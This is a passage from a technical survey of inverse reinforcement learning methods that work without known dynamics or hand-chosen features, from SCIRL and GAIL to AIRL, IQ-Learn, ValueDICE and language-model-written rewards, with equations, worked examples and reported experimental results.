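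where $\epsilon_c$ is the classifier's error rate, $\epsilon_Q$ measures the error from the estimated feature expectations, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in any state. $C$ is at least 1 and grows if other policies can often reach states that the expert rarely visits. Even with $C = 1$ and perfect feature expectations, an error rate of 1% and $\gamma = 0.9$ give a bound of $1.8R_{\max}$, compared with a largest possible total of $10R_{\max}$. The guarantee doesn't cover the shortcut for other actions. It also only limits how bad the expert looks under the learned reward, so a policy that is optimal for this reward could still be poor by the expert's own standards.

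#### Classification followed by regression

Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, do without feature expectations. They first train any classifier that gives each action a score $q(s,a)$. They then treat the scores as values and work backward. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so the reward is

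$$\hat r_i = q(s_i,a_i) - \gamma \max_{a'} q(s'_i,a').$$

If an action scores 5, the best action in the next state scores 4, and $\gamma = 0.9$, then the reward is $5 - 3.6 = 1.4$. A regression fitted to rewards computed this way predicts the reward of any state and action.

If only expert transitions are available, the regression has no examples of other actions and might give them high rewards. Klein therefore adds an artificial example for each action the expert didn't take, with a reward one unit below the lowest calculated reward. As with SCIRL, the guarantee does not cover this addition. The guarantee is otherwise easier to use because it depends on ordinary classification and regression errors, which designers know how to reduce.

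The cascaded method is closely related to cloning. The classifier's scores satisfy the equation for optimal values under the exact rewards, so planning with those rewards returns the classifier's own policy. Under the original dynamics, any improvement over the cloned policy must come from how the regression generalizes or from the artificial examples.

The scores also contain arbitrary constants. Adding 10 to every score in one state does not change which action the classifier picks there, but it does change the rewards. In the original environment, this change is potential shaping and does not affect which policy is best. Under new dynamics it may, because the regression averaged the effect over the old next states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) returns to this two-part approach and makes the reward unique by normalizing it, such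 as by fixing the reward of one action in each state.

#### Two models for unknown environments

*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) gives two further methods that learn from expert trajectories. Like maximum entropy IRL, both assume that the expert takes better actions more often. They also take a list of features as given.

One method uses the expert's transitions to estimate the values of actions as a linear function of the unknown reward weights. It then finds the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. This is a concave problem, so a standard optimizer can reach the best solution. For actions the expert never took, the method extrapolates from the value features.

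The other method skips the reward and fits the value weights $w$ directly, by maximizing

$$\sum_t \Big[\beta\, w \cdot g(s_t,a_t) - \ln \sum_{a} e^{\beta\, w \cdot g(s_t,a)}\Big],$$

where $g$ lists the value features and $\beta$ sets how consistently the expert picks better actions. This is the log-likelihood of a linear classifier. It contains no reward and no next state, so the method is behavior cloning under another name.

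Tossou and Dimitrakakis compared both methods with six IRL methods that knew the dynamics. On blackjack, the method that fits a reward did better than the best of the six. On a 32-by-32 grid where moves failed 30% of the time, the cloning method did slightly better than all the others with few demonstrations. In tic-tac-toe, both methods did better against a random opponent than the expert they had learned from did, and their policies never lost to an optimal player.

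Tossou and Dimitrakakis attribute that last result to treating the expert as imperfect and recovering its true reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because the cloning method did equally well without fitting a reward. In tic-tac-toe, the designers had also supplied a small part of the dynamics, since the value features described the board that would result from each possible move.

### Reweighting other logged behavior

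All of these methods rely on a guess about what happens after an action the expert didn't take. Records of other behavior, such as a vehicle taking random actions, provide evidence about these outcomes. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) uses such records to estimate the learner's feature totals, which maximum entropy IRL calculates from the dynamics in its forward pass.

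Their method looks for the distribution over trajectories that is closest to the one under some baseline policy, while matching the expert's features to within a tolerance. The solution is

$$P(\tau) \propto D(\tau)\,U(\tau)\,e^{w \cdot \phi(\tau)}.$$

$D(\tau)$ multiplies together all the transition probabilities along the trajectory, and $U(\tau)$ does the same for the baseline policy's action probabilities. If $b(\tau)$ is the corresponding product for the policy that produced the log, a trajectory appears in the log with probability $D(\tau)\,b(\tau)$. To estimate averages under $P$, the program gives each logged trajectory an importance weight, the ratio of the two probabilities:

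$$\frac{D(\tau)\,U(\tau)\,e^{w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{D(\tau)\,b(\tau)} = \frac{U(\tau)}{b(\tau)}\,e^{w \cdot \phi(\tau)}.$$

The unknown $D(\tau)$ cancels, so the program doesn't need the probabilities of the actions' outcomes. The log already contains those outcomes in the right proportions. The program then corrects the reward weights as maximum entropy IRL does, using the weighted average over the log as the learner's feature totals.

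Importance weighting can let a few trajectories dominate the average, even when the log is large. Suppose the log has three trajectories with totals of 0, 1 and 5 on the only feature, the reward weight is 1, and the baseline is the policy that produced the log. The importance weights are 1, 2.7 and 148, so the third trajectory gets 98% of the total weight. As the reward becomes better at distinguishing good behavior from bad, fewer of the logged trajectories have much effect on the average. Reweighting cannot help if none of them resembles what the expert did.

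The ratio $U/b$ can make this worse. If the two policies' probabilities differ by 10% at each step, always in the same direction, the ratio after 40 steps is about 45. Using the logging policy as the baseline avoids this problem and removes the need to know its action probabilities, but the solution then favors trajectories that were common in the log.

Relative entropy IRL also has trouble with random outcomes. Its distribution over trajectories has the same form as the one in the original 2008 maximum entropy method, which treats the expert as able to count on good luck. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) say in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that relative entropy IRL can therefore be a poor choice when chance affects what the expert does.

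#### Racing, a grid and a ball in a cup

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, using ten expert demonstrations and a varying number of random runs. Both the method and maximum entropy IRL with a model fitted to the random runs learned a nearly optimal reward. Fitting that model was easier because the possible next states were given, so the program only had to estimate how often actions succeeded.

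On a 50 by 50 grid, the fitted model was inaccurate, and maximum entropy IRL failed to learn that the goal had a high reward. But relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and ten random runs.

The racetrack test also included a copying program, which chose each action by majority vote among the nearest states where the expert's action was known. It became optimal after about 100 demonstrations. Boularias and colleagues warn against comparing this result directly with those of the IRL methods, which had ten demonstrations plus the random runs. The copying program also relied on the dynamics, since it measured the distance between two states by the length of the shortest path between them.

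In a third test, the task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The program had ten recorded human successes and 290 features. When it also had 1,000 sampled trajectories to learn from, the policies found with its learned reward succeeded every time in simulation.

These tests show that the log can replace the model in learning the reward, but not that it can do so in deriving a policy. On the racetrack and the grid, Boularias and colleagues derived policies using the true dynamics so that errors in policy learning wouldn't obscure the quality of the rewards, which is reasonable for comparing rewards. For the ball and cup, they searched for better movements in a simulator, starting from seven other human recordings that they had altered so that the ball missed.

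### Fitting a model along with the reward

The failure on the grid shows the risk of estimating the dynamics first and treating the estimate as the truth. An expert's log makes this risk greater, because it mostly contains good actions in good states. Herman and colleagues therefore estimate the reward and the dynamics together, by choosing reward weights $w$ and transition parameters $\eta$ to maximize

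$$\sum_t \Big[\ln \pi_{w,\eta}(a_t \mid s_t) + \ln p_\eta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The term on the right is the usual evidence about the dynamics, which comes from what happened after each action. The term on the left adds evidence from the expert's choices. If the expert avoids a forest, moving through it may be unreliable, and the program can infer this even if the log contains few trips there.

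The difficulty is that the expert may also just dislike forests. Suppose that eight travelers in ten avoid a bridge, which under the maximum entropy model makes the bridge worth 1.39 less to them than the detour. Let the bridge be worth 1 more than the detour when it is open and 3 less when it is closed. If it is closed a fraction $x$ of the time and the travelers dislike bridges by an amount $d$, then

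$$1 - 4x - d = -1.39.$$

The bridge might never be closed and the travelers might have a dislike of 2.39 for it, or it might be closed 60% of the time and they might not dislike it. We can't tell which from the travelers' choices. The only direct evidence is what happened to the two who tried the bridge.

Herman and colleagues limited this ambiguity by using only two reward features, the brightness of a satellite image and whether the agent had reached the goal. They also assumed that movement works the same way everywhere in the forest and the same way everywhere on open ground, which left 45 transition parameters for the whole map. The demonstrations came from an agent that moved successfully 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in the forest.

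Joint estimation predicted new demonstrations better than maximum entropy IRL with a separately fitted model, and needed far fewer demonstrations to do well. Its estimates of the dynamics were also more accurate, and its advantage held on a second map. Relative entropy IRL did worst, but it was at a disadvantage because there was no log of other behavior, so Herman and colleagues had to generate one from dynamics and a policy estimated from the expert's demonstrations.

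The program uses the fitted model both to learn the reward and to derive a policy, so neither step needs the true model. But after each update, it has to solve the planning problem and compute how the solution depends on every parameter. For the town with 100 intersections and four directions at each, with 47 parameters as in the satellite test, computing that dependence directly takes about 3 billion operations per update. An iterative method takes about 7.5 million per pass. Both numbers grow at least quadratically with the number of state-action pairs.

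The joint method can also allow for experts who are wrong about the dynamics. Herman and colleagues define separate parameters for the true dynamics and the expert's beliefs about them, although they assumed in their experiments that the two were the same.

#### Penalties for uncertainty

Large problems need flexible models such as neural networks, which can be badly wrong about actions that the log doesn't cover. A planner will exploit these errors. For example, if a fitted model includes a fast road across a lake, the planner's policy will take that road. The experts never took it, so the program will lower the reward for speed to account for their behavior.

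The usual remedy in offline model-based IRL is to subtract a penalty from the reward during planning:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's uncertainty about an action, for instance by how much the predictions of several separately trained models differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The planner now avoids the lake because no data cover it, and the reward for speed is unchanged.

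*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) uses this idea in a maximum likelihood method. An inner step finds the best policy under the penalized reward in the fitted model, and an outer step adjusts the reward to make the expert's actions more probable under that policy. CLARE, also from 2023, builds the caution into the learned reward, which favors behavior that the data support over behavior that occurs only in the fitted model.

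A penalty on unfamiliar places can also hide what the expert wanted. If experts avoid a real road because they dislike it, the log has no data about that road, so the penalty already discourages taking it and the learned reward need not be low there. With a larger $\lambda$, more of the expert's behavior looks like a preference for familiar places. Someone who later uses the reward without the penalty, or with a better model, may get behavior the expert would not have chosen.

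### Practice in place of a model

A learner that can act in the environment doesn't need to predict where its policy leads, because it can observe the result. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, makes practice part of the learning loop:

1. Let the current policy act, and record the state-action pairs.
2. Train a classifier $D(s,a)$ to estimate the probability that a pair came from the expert and not the learner.
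3. Reward the learner for pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning with this reward, and go back to step 1.

*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) explains why this works. A common choice for the reward is $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$. If the classifier is as good as possible, this equals

$$\ln\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a)},$$

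where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the shares of time that the expert and the learner spend on a pair. If the expert spends 6% of the time braking behind a slow car and the learner spends 2%, the classifier outputs 0.75 and the reward is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The reward thus directs the learner toward whatever it does too rarely. Because the shares cover states as well as actions, it also discourages mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states.

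GAIL learns both a reward and a policy without a model of the dynamics. But once the learner matches the expert, the ratio of their state-action densities is 1 and the reward is zero everywhere. The final reward is therefore useless for planning in a new environment, and GAIL, like behavioral cloning, produces only a policy.

#### AIRL's reward

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), changes the classifier so that a usable reward remains. The classifier has the form

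$$D = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $g$ and $h$ are neural networks.

When the learner matches the expert, the classifier's best output is $D = 1/2$, which requires $f = \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. In the maximum entropy model, $\ln \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If the reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, this difference is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which has the same form as $f$. So $g$ can represent the reward and $h$ the value function. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant under these conditions and another on how the states are connected.

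The conditions exclude many ordinary tasks. A reward that depends only on the state can't account for the discomfort of hard braking unless the state records how hard the car is braking. The results of actions in traffic are also uncertain. When the conditions don't hold, AIRL still trains a policy, but $g$ is no longer guaranteed to represent the expert's reward.

#### IQ-Learn

GAIL and AIRL alternate between training a classifier and training a policy, and each change to one alters the problem for the other. IQ-Learn, a method from 2021, trains a single function $Q(s,a)$ instead. The policy and the value function $V$ follow from it as in maximum entropy IRL, and so does the reward:

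$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

This is the same backward calculation as in the cascaded method, with a soft maximum. The difference is that the cascaded method calculates rewards after training a classifier, while IQ-Learn includes them in the training objective. In its simplest form, the objective is to make the expert's rewards high compared with the value of the starting state:

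$$\mathbb{E}_E\big[Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_E$ is over the expert's steps, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ on step $t$. Along the expert's trajectories, the average of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ is exactly $(1-\gamma)V(s_0)$, because all the later terms cancel. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_E\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_E\big[\ln \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

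which is the log-likelihood that behavior cloning maximizes, apart from the discounting. IQ-Learn differs from cloning because it also penalizes large rewards. The penalty depends on the next state, so it links the values of states that follow each other. Offline, IQ-Learn is therefore cloning with a form of regularization based on the dynamics in the log. Practice adds something that cloning lacks, because the penalty and the values can then cover states that the learner reaches and the expert did not.

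### When distribution matching reduces to cloning

*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* introduced ValueDICE, which trains a policy to match the expert's distribution of state-action pairs without GAIL's separate reinforcement learning step. Its objective can be calculated from the expert's transitions alone, and in the original experiments it did better than behavioral cloning even offline. This is surprising because lower bounds imply that no offline method can do much better than cloning in the worst case.

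In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with one expert trajectory per task. The cloned policy did well early in training and then got worse, a sign of overfitting. ValueDICE included a form of regularization that the cloning program lacked, and without it ValueDICE did poorly too. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, cloning performed about as well as ValueDICE and came close to the expert.

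Their theoretical explanation is that offline training only involves states the expert visited. Matching distributions has an advantage over cloning when it can teach a learner what to do in other states, and the expert's log has no information about that. In the states the log covers, the best way to match the expert is to take the recorded action.

Li and colleagues prove parts of this. For a finite problem with a discount factor of zero, the cloned policy is one of the optimal solutions of ValueDICE's objective. For a finite problem with a fixed horizon and a single trajectory, it is the only optimal solution if the method measures the mismatch by summing absolute differences. Neither result covers ValueDICE as people use it, with a discount factor of 0.99 and neural networks. The evidence for that case comes from experiments, in which offline training with ValueDICE also reduced the cloning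 loss. The argument about unvisited states makes the general conclusion likely, but Li and colleagues present it as a conjecture for other adversarial methods.

#### What the early comparisons measured

The same work helps explain why GAIL looked so much better than cloning in 2016. Ho and Ermon reported that GAIL could match the expert on simulated walking and running tasks with few demonstrations, while cloning could not. But they kept only scattered steps from each demonstration. Keeping one step in 20 from a 1,000-step run leaves a cloned policy with 50 examples and gaps between them, which GAIL can fill by practicing in the simulator.

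Cloning is much easier with complete trajectories. These simulators are nearly deterministic and every run starts in nearly the same position, so a policy that reproduces the recorded actions stays close to the recorded states. For finite, deterministic problems, the bound on cloning's loss grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically. Li and colleagues conclude that a single complete trajectory is enough for cloning on many of these tasks, which makes them a weak test of whether practice is worthwhile.

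ValueDICE failed when given only one step in 20 from ten trajectories, even when it could interact with the environment. An older adversarial method called DAC still worked with the same data. Both methods try to match the same distribution, so Li and colleagues attribute the failure to optimization. Unlike ValueDICE, DAC calculates its training targets with a slowly changing copy of its network, a common way to keep value estimates from diverging.

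These results indicate that adversarial methods are useful in fewer situations than the first comparisons suggested. They help when the learner can practice easily and the demonstrations have gaps, or when the environment is random enough that a cloned policy ends up in new states. Stability is still a problem in 2026. In April, researchers proposed mixing direct supervision into the training of AIRL's classifier to make it more reliable. Diffusion policies and π0.5, the strong robot policies in the earlier retrieval comparisons, learn by cloning demonstrations instead.

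### The price of each substitute

| What replaces the model | Methods | Is a true model necessary to learn the reward? | Is one necessary to derive a policy? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | SCIRL, cascaded IRL | No | Yes, or more data or practice | Guesses about actions the expert didn't take |
| Other logged transitions | Relative entropy IRL | No | Yes, or a log broad enough for offline reinforcement learning | A log that includes behavior close to the expert's |
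| A fitted model | Joint estimation, penalized offline IRL | No | No | Repeated planning, and model errors that distort the reward |
| Practice | GAIL, AIRL, IQ-Learn | No | No | Many steps in the environment, and unstable training for some methods |

On the simulated highway, SCIRL learned a reward from 400 expert transitions about 100 times faster than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which ran for 70 rounds and had to plan in each one. This comparison doesn't include the time needed to plan the final policy.

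Methods that practice need, above all, a lot of time in the environment. Li and colleagues put GAIL's requirement at about 3 million steps for a typical simulated walking task. A simulator can run these quickly, but a real robot making 20 decisions per second would need about 42 hours of continuous movement. Much of that movement would be under a policy that doesn't work yet, and someone would have to reset the robot after each fall.

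How practical it is to learn from logged data depends on who produced it. Random runs are easy to collect on a simulated racetrack, where crashes do no harm. A hospital can't give patients random treatments, and its records come from doctors who were all trying to choose well. With those records, relative entropy IRL would have little to reweight, a fitted model would be least reliable for the treatments doctors avoid, and the shortcut in SCIRL would treat giving a dangerous drug as a harmless delay.

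## Learning a reward without hand-chosen features

SCIRL, relative entropy IRL and joint estimation do not need to be given a model of the dynamics, but they all still need a list of reward features.

### A missing feature at the junction

If the features omit roughness, as in the earlier example, a reward fits the travelers' 8:2 split only if its weight on length is $\ln 4$, or about +1.39. Each extra unit of length then makes a road four times as popular. If a third road opens, also smooth and 5 units long, the predicted ratio of travelers on the three roads is $4^2 : 4^3 : 4^5$, or 16:64:1,024. The program predicts that 93% of travelers will take the longest road. If their real costs are 1 per unit of length and 2.39 per unit of roughness, only about 10% will.

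A badly measured feature usually does less harm than a missing one. Suppose an inspector recorded the rough route's roughness as 0.5 instead of 1. Penalties of 1 for length and 4.77 for roughness still fit the log, and the prediction for the new road is still 10%. Random errors across many junctions are worse, because they shrink the estimated penalty for roughness and shift some of its effect to length. But a reward that penalizes length can still fit, whereas no such reward fits this log when roughness is missing.

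More travelers at the same junction would not reveal the mistake, but a log from a junction with two smooth roads would.

### Building features from simpler parts

One answer is to give the program many simple measurements and let it construct the features. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called FIRL that alternates between two steps:

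1. Find a reward that makes the expert's actions optimal and stays as close as possible to what the current features can express.
2. Fit a decision tree to that reward. The tree splits the states by one measurement at a time, and each final branch, such as "speed is 3 and a police car is near", becomes a new feature.

An earlier method, MMPBoost, uses boosting. It trains a classifier to separate states on the expert's path from states on the best path under the current reward, then adds the classifier's output as a feature.

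Levine and colleagues compared the two on a simulated highway, where one expert drove fast but avoided speeding in the right lane. Most of the supplied measurements were irrelevant.

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 1.07 |
| Linear method that MMPBoost extends | 27.0% | 1.07 |
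| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.05 |

Boosting did poorly because it cannot discard the irrelevant measurements. When it started from a single relevant feature, its average speed rose to match the expert's, but its policy sometimes sped in the right lane, which was the only thing this expert avoided.

One weakness of FIRL is that its first step needs the true dynamics. Another is that it assumes the expert never makes mistakes, so it can build elaborate features to explain an expert's mistakes.

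*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) builds its candidate features from powers and products of the state variables instead. Matching the averages of a variable and its square also matches its variance, so these features can capture the spread of the expert's behavior as well as its average. The program then keeps the candidates whose totals correlate best with the probability of the trajectories.

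Neither approach helps if nobody recorded roughness or anything that depends on it.

### Rewards from a learned similarity

A weighted sum also fails when the right measurements are present but act together. Driving fast may be fine, and so may driving near a police car, but not both at once. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the weighted sum with a non-parametric reward. The program keeps a set of reference states and calculates the reward anywhere else from theirs, with similar states counting for more. It measures similarity by

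$$k(x_i, x_j) = \beta \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \Lambda_m (x_{im} - x_{jm})^2\Big),$$

where $x_{im}$ is the $m$-th feature of state $i$, $\Lambda_m$ is the relevance of that feature and $\beta$ sets the overall scale of the reward. Suppose two roads differ by 1 in roughness and by 5 in the number of streetlights. If the relevances are 4 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1, their similarity is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, and the streetlights make no difference. Two equally rough roads have a similarity of 1 and must have the same reward.

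This resembles looking up stored examples in non-parametric imitation, except that the program must infer the rewards of the reference states. It infers these rewards and the relevances together by maximizing the probability of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model. An extra term favors simple rewards that depend on few features.

The main test, Objectworld, is a 32-by-32 grid scattered with colored objects. A cell has a positive reward if it is within 3 cells of one color and 2 cells of another, a negative reward if it is near only the first, and zero otherwise. The other colors don't affect the reward. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the learned reward led to policies as good as those from the true reward, and adding more of these other colors did little harm. Linear maximum entropy IRL could not represent the reward.

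A highway test came closer to the missing-feature problem. The expert drove as fast as possible but slowed down near police vehicles. On the training highways, the Gaussian-process method did only slightly better than the linear methods and FIRL when the features were discrete. On new highways, it did much better. The other methods had learned rewards that explained the recorded driving through the wrong features, and these errors became obvious only when the traffic changed.

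Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tests that are hard for linear methods. They expect little difference between their method and linear ones when the available features already add up to the right reward. Their method also takes the dynamics and the basic measurements as given.

The Gaussian-process method also assumes that similar states have similar rewards, which can be false. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) built a test called Binaryworld, in which every cell is red or blue. The reward is positive if exactly four cells in the surrounding 3-by-3 block are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one cell can reverse the reward, while two blocks that differ in eight of their nine cells can have the same reward. The Gaussian-process method got some familiar blocks right but was inaccurate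 on new ones, and it needed many more demonstrations to cover the 512 possible blocks.

### Neural-network rewards

Wulfmeier and colleagues used a neural network for the reward, which requires only a small change to maximum entropy IRL. In the linear version, the gradient is the difference between the expert's feature totals and the learner's. With a network $r_\theta(s)$, it is

$$\sum_s \big(D_E(s) - D_\theta(s)\big)\, \frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta},$$

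where $D_E(s)$ and $D_\theta(s)$ are how often the expert and the learner visit state $s$. If the expert visits a state more than the learner does, training adjusts the network to raise the reward there, which also changes the reward of other states with similar inputs. Calculating $D_\theta$ still takes the same backward and forward passes through known dynamics.

The network learned Binaryworld's counting rule accurately. On Objectworld, it matched the Gaussian process only with more demonstrations, and it overfitted slightly more as the number of irrelevant colors grew.

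Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested the network with only the contents of each cell as input, without the distances or neighborhoods that had served as features. The network learned these spatial relationships itself and came close to its earlier performance, but again needed more demonstrations. They argue that this need matters little for robots that collect their own data, but a robot can only collect its own practice runs, and the expert demonstrations must still come from an expert.

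#### Unknown dynamics and features together

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) handled both unknown dynamics and unknown features on a real robot arm. Relative entropy IRL works poorly when none of the logged trajectories resembles the expert's, so this method keeps generating better ones. The robot runs its current policy a few times, the program adjusts a neural-network cost (a reward with the sign reversed) to give the demonstrations a lower cost than these attempts, and then it improves the policy under the new cost. Rough local models fitted to the attempts take the place of known dynamics.

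A network with thousands of weights can fit 25 to 30 demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages sudden changes in the cost along a trajectory. The other penalizes a cost that doesn't fall steadily during a demonstration, which makes sense if the task is to reach a goal and the expert never has to move away from it first.

The robot had to place a plate gently in a rack and pour almonds into a cup. The table gives success rates.

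| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: policy trained with the cost | Guided cost learning: cost reused for a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Learning the cost for the plate task took 90 practice attempts. The learned costs worked better than two alternatives. A simpler cost without a hidden network failed completely at pouring, and a hand-written cost for the plate task led to a cracked plate.

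In the pouring task, when the cup was in a new position, the robot did much better if it repeated the whole learning process than if it reused the old cost. This result is less encouraging for IRL, because reuse is the main reason to learn a reward. Finn and colleagues attribute it to costs that explain the demonstrations only locally, and they point out that one can keep the policy and discard the cost.

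The designers also chose inputs that supplied some of the information features normally provide. In the plate task, the network's inputs were the position and speed of the gripper relative to the target, so it didn't have to learn that the target mattered. In the almond task, a separate network had already reduced the camera images to a few points. When Finn and colleagues tried to learn a cost directly from pixels, they found the problem "too underdetermined to succeed".

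### Deriving the reward space from the expert's policy

*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) calculates reward features from a cloned policy instead of having someone choose them. The method uses only expert trajectories and has no planning loop.

It begins by cloning the expert as a policy $\pi_\theta$ with a few adjustable parameters $\theta$. If the expert is optimal, a small change to any parameter should not improve the total reward, so

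$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) = 0,$$

where $d(s,a)$ is how often the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and $Q$ is the unknown value of each action. This is a set of linear equations in $Q$, and standard software can find a basis for all its solutions.

The method turns each solution into a reward by subtracting the policy's average value in each state. The result measures how much better or worse each action is than the expert's usual behavior. Many rewards qualify, so the last step picks one under which performance falls sharply when the policy's parameters move away from the expert's.

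Applying this to the junction reveals a catch. Let the policy have one parameter, which sets the probability of taking the smooth route. The equation becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.2\, Q_{\text{smooth}} - 0.2 \times 0.8\, Q_{\text{rough}} = 0,$$

so the two routes must have equal values, and subtracting the average leaves a reward of zero for both. This follows from treating the travelers as exactly optimal. The same thing happens in larger problems if the policy can set the probability of every action separately and the log covers all of them.

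A useful reward therefore depends on a restricted policy. Metelli and colleagues first tested a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger, using a policy based on four features of the state: the taxi's location, the passenger's location, the destination and whether the passenger is on board. In two continuous tasks, they fixed the amount of randomness in the policy in advance, so the equation constrained only the average action. The designer therefore has to choose policy features or a level of randomness instead of listing reward features.

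Using fewer policy parameters also makes the reward more ambiguous. For the town with 100 intersections and four directions at each, a policy with two parameters leaves at least 398 independent value functions that satisfy the equation. The most flexible policy leaves 100, but these don't help because they give every action in a state the same value.

The method worked well with suitable policies. Given 100 taxi trips, it found a reward that trained new policies faster than the true reward did, and random mistakes by the expert harmed it much less than they harmed cloning. Given 20 demonstrations of driving a car up a hill, in which 10% of the actions were random, it found a reward that led to a better policy than cloning did.

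Faster training is plausible because an advantage scores each action immediately, while the true reward may come only when the passenger reaches the destination. But an advantage also reflects what happens after the action, so it can become wrong if the dynamics change. Training the new policies still required practice or further data.

The reward is also defined only for the state-action pairs in the log. For other pairs, Metelli and colleagues suggest assigning a large penalty or, in continuous problems, averaging the rewards of the nearest recorded pairs. Those averages use straight-line distance, so they depend on the choice of units, as nearest-neighbor imitation does.

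### Asking people and language models what matters

Demonstrations show what to do but only hint at why. More recent methods collect separate evidence about which features matter.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person teaches the robot a missing feature directly. When the known features can't explain a correction, the person guides the robot from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. A neural network then learns to output a value that decreases along that path. In the junction example, someone could teach roughness by driving from a rough track onto a smooth road. The method needed less data and generalized better than learning the whole reward from demonstrations with a neural network. But the person must know what the feature is and be able to reach states that show it.

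#### Instructions that mark relevant measurements

In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person gives a short instruction with each demonstration. The task is to hand over a mug, and the state consists of 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the robot's gripper, a table, a laptop and a person. A language model reads the instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant. Training then adds the penalty

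$$\lambda \sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\big|r_\theta(s^{(j)}) - r_\theta(s)\big|,$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for a relevant number and 0 otherwise, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with random noise added to number $j$. The penalty discourages the reward from depending on the irrelevant numbers. Deleting them would be simpler, but then one wrong mark could remove something essential.

If the instruction is just "Stay away", the language model infers what the robot was avoiding by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path.

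Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated people who liked, disliked or ignored each of five things, such as being close to the laptop, which gives 242 different preferences. The method did up to 15% better than earlier methods that use instructions, with up to 4.7 times less data. All five things could be calculated from the 19 numbers. If someone cared about how full the mug was, there would be no right numbers to mark, because fullness can't be calculated from those 19.

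#### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the whole reward as a short Python program. The model proposes several programs based on some expert and random trajectories. *GRACE* scores each program by how well it separates expert states from the others, using the same kind of classifier as AIRL. The language model then revises the better programs using the states they got wrong, and the best program serves as the reward for training a policy by reinforcement learning. If necessary, the policy's own trajectories become new negative examples.

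On BabyAI, a set of maze tasks, a policy trained this way on many tasks succeeded 92% of the time with eight expert trajectories per task, compared with 95% for a policy trained with the true reward. GAIL reached only 31% with 2,000 trajectories per task, even though its classifier was a pretrained model for images and text. So a pretrained representation does not guarantee a good reward, although GAIL's unstable training may also have contributed to its low success rate.

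The designers knew that each maze ends when the task is complete, so they helped the programs by labeling only the last state of each demonstration as a success. They gave GAIL the same help.

Sapora and colleagues made new maze tasks that the language model could not have seen in its training data. On one of these, opening a matching door, policies trained with the generated code succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained with the true reward. The code had perfectly separated expert states from the others in all the maze tasks, so passing that test doesn't guarantee a reward that a policy can learn from.

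The approach also worked less well with long lists of numbers. On a simulated humanoid, the generated rewards led to average scores of about 5,800 to 5,900, compared with about 6,500 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Each simulated walking or running task took around 2,000 calls to the language model.

Pretrained models also supply the representation when the task is writing text. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes learning rewards from expert answers when no rule can check whether an answer is good. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) includes one such method, which trains the reward to distinguish expert text from the model's own.

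### The cost of flexibility

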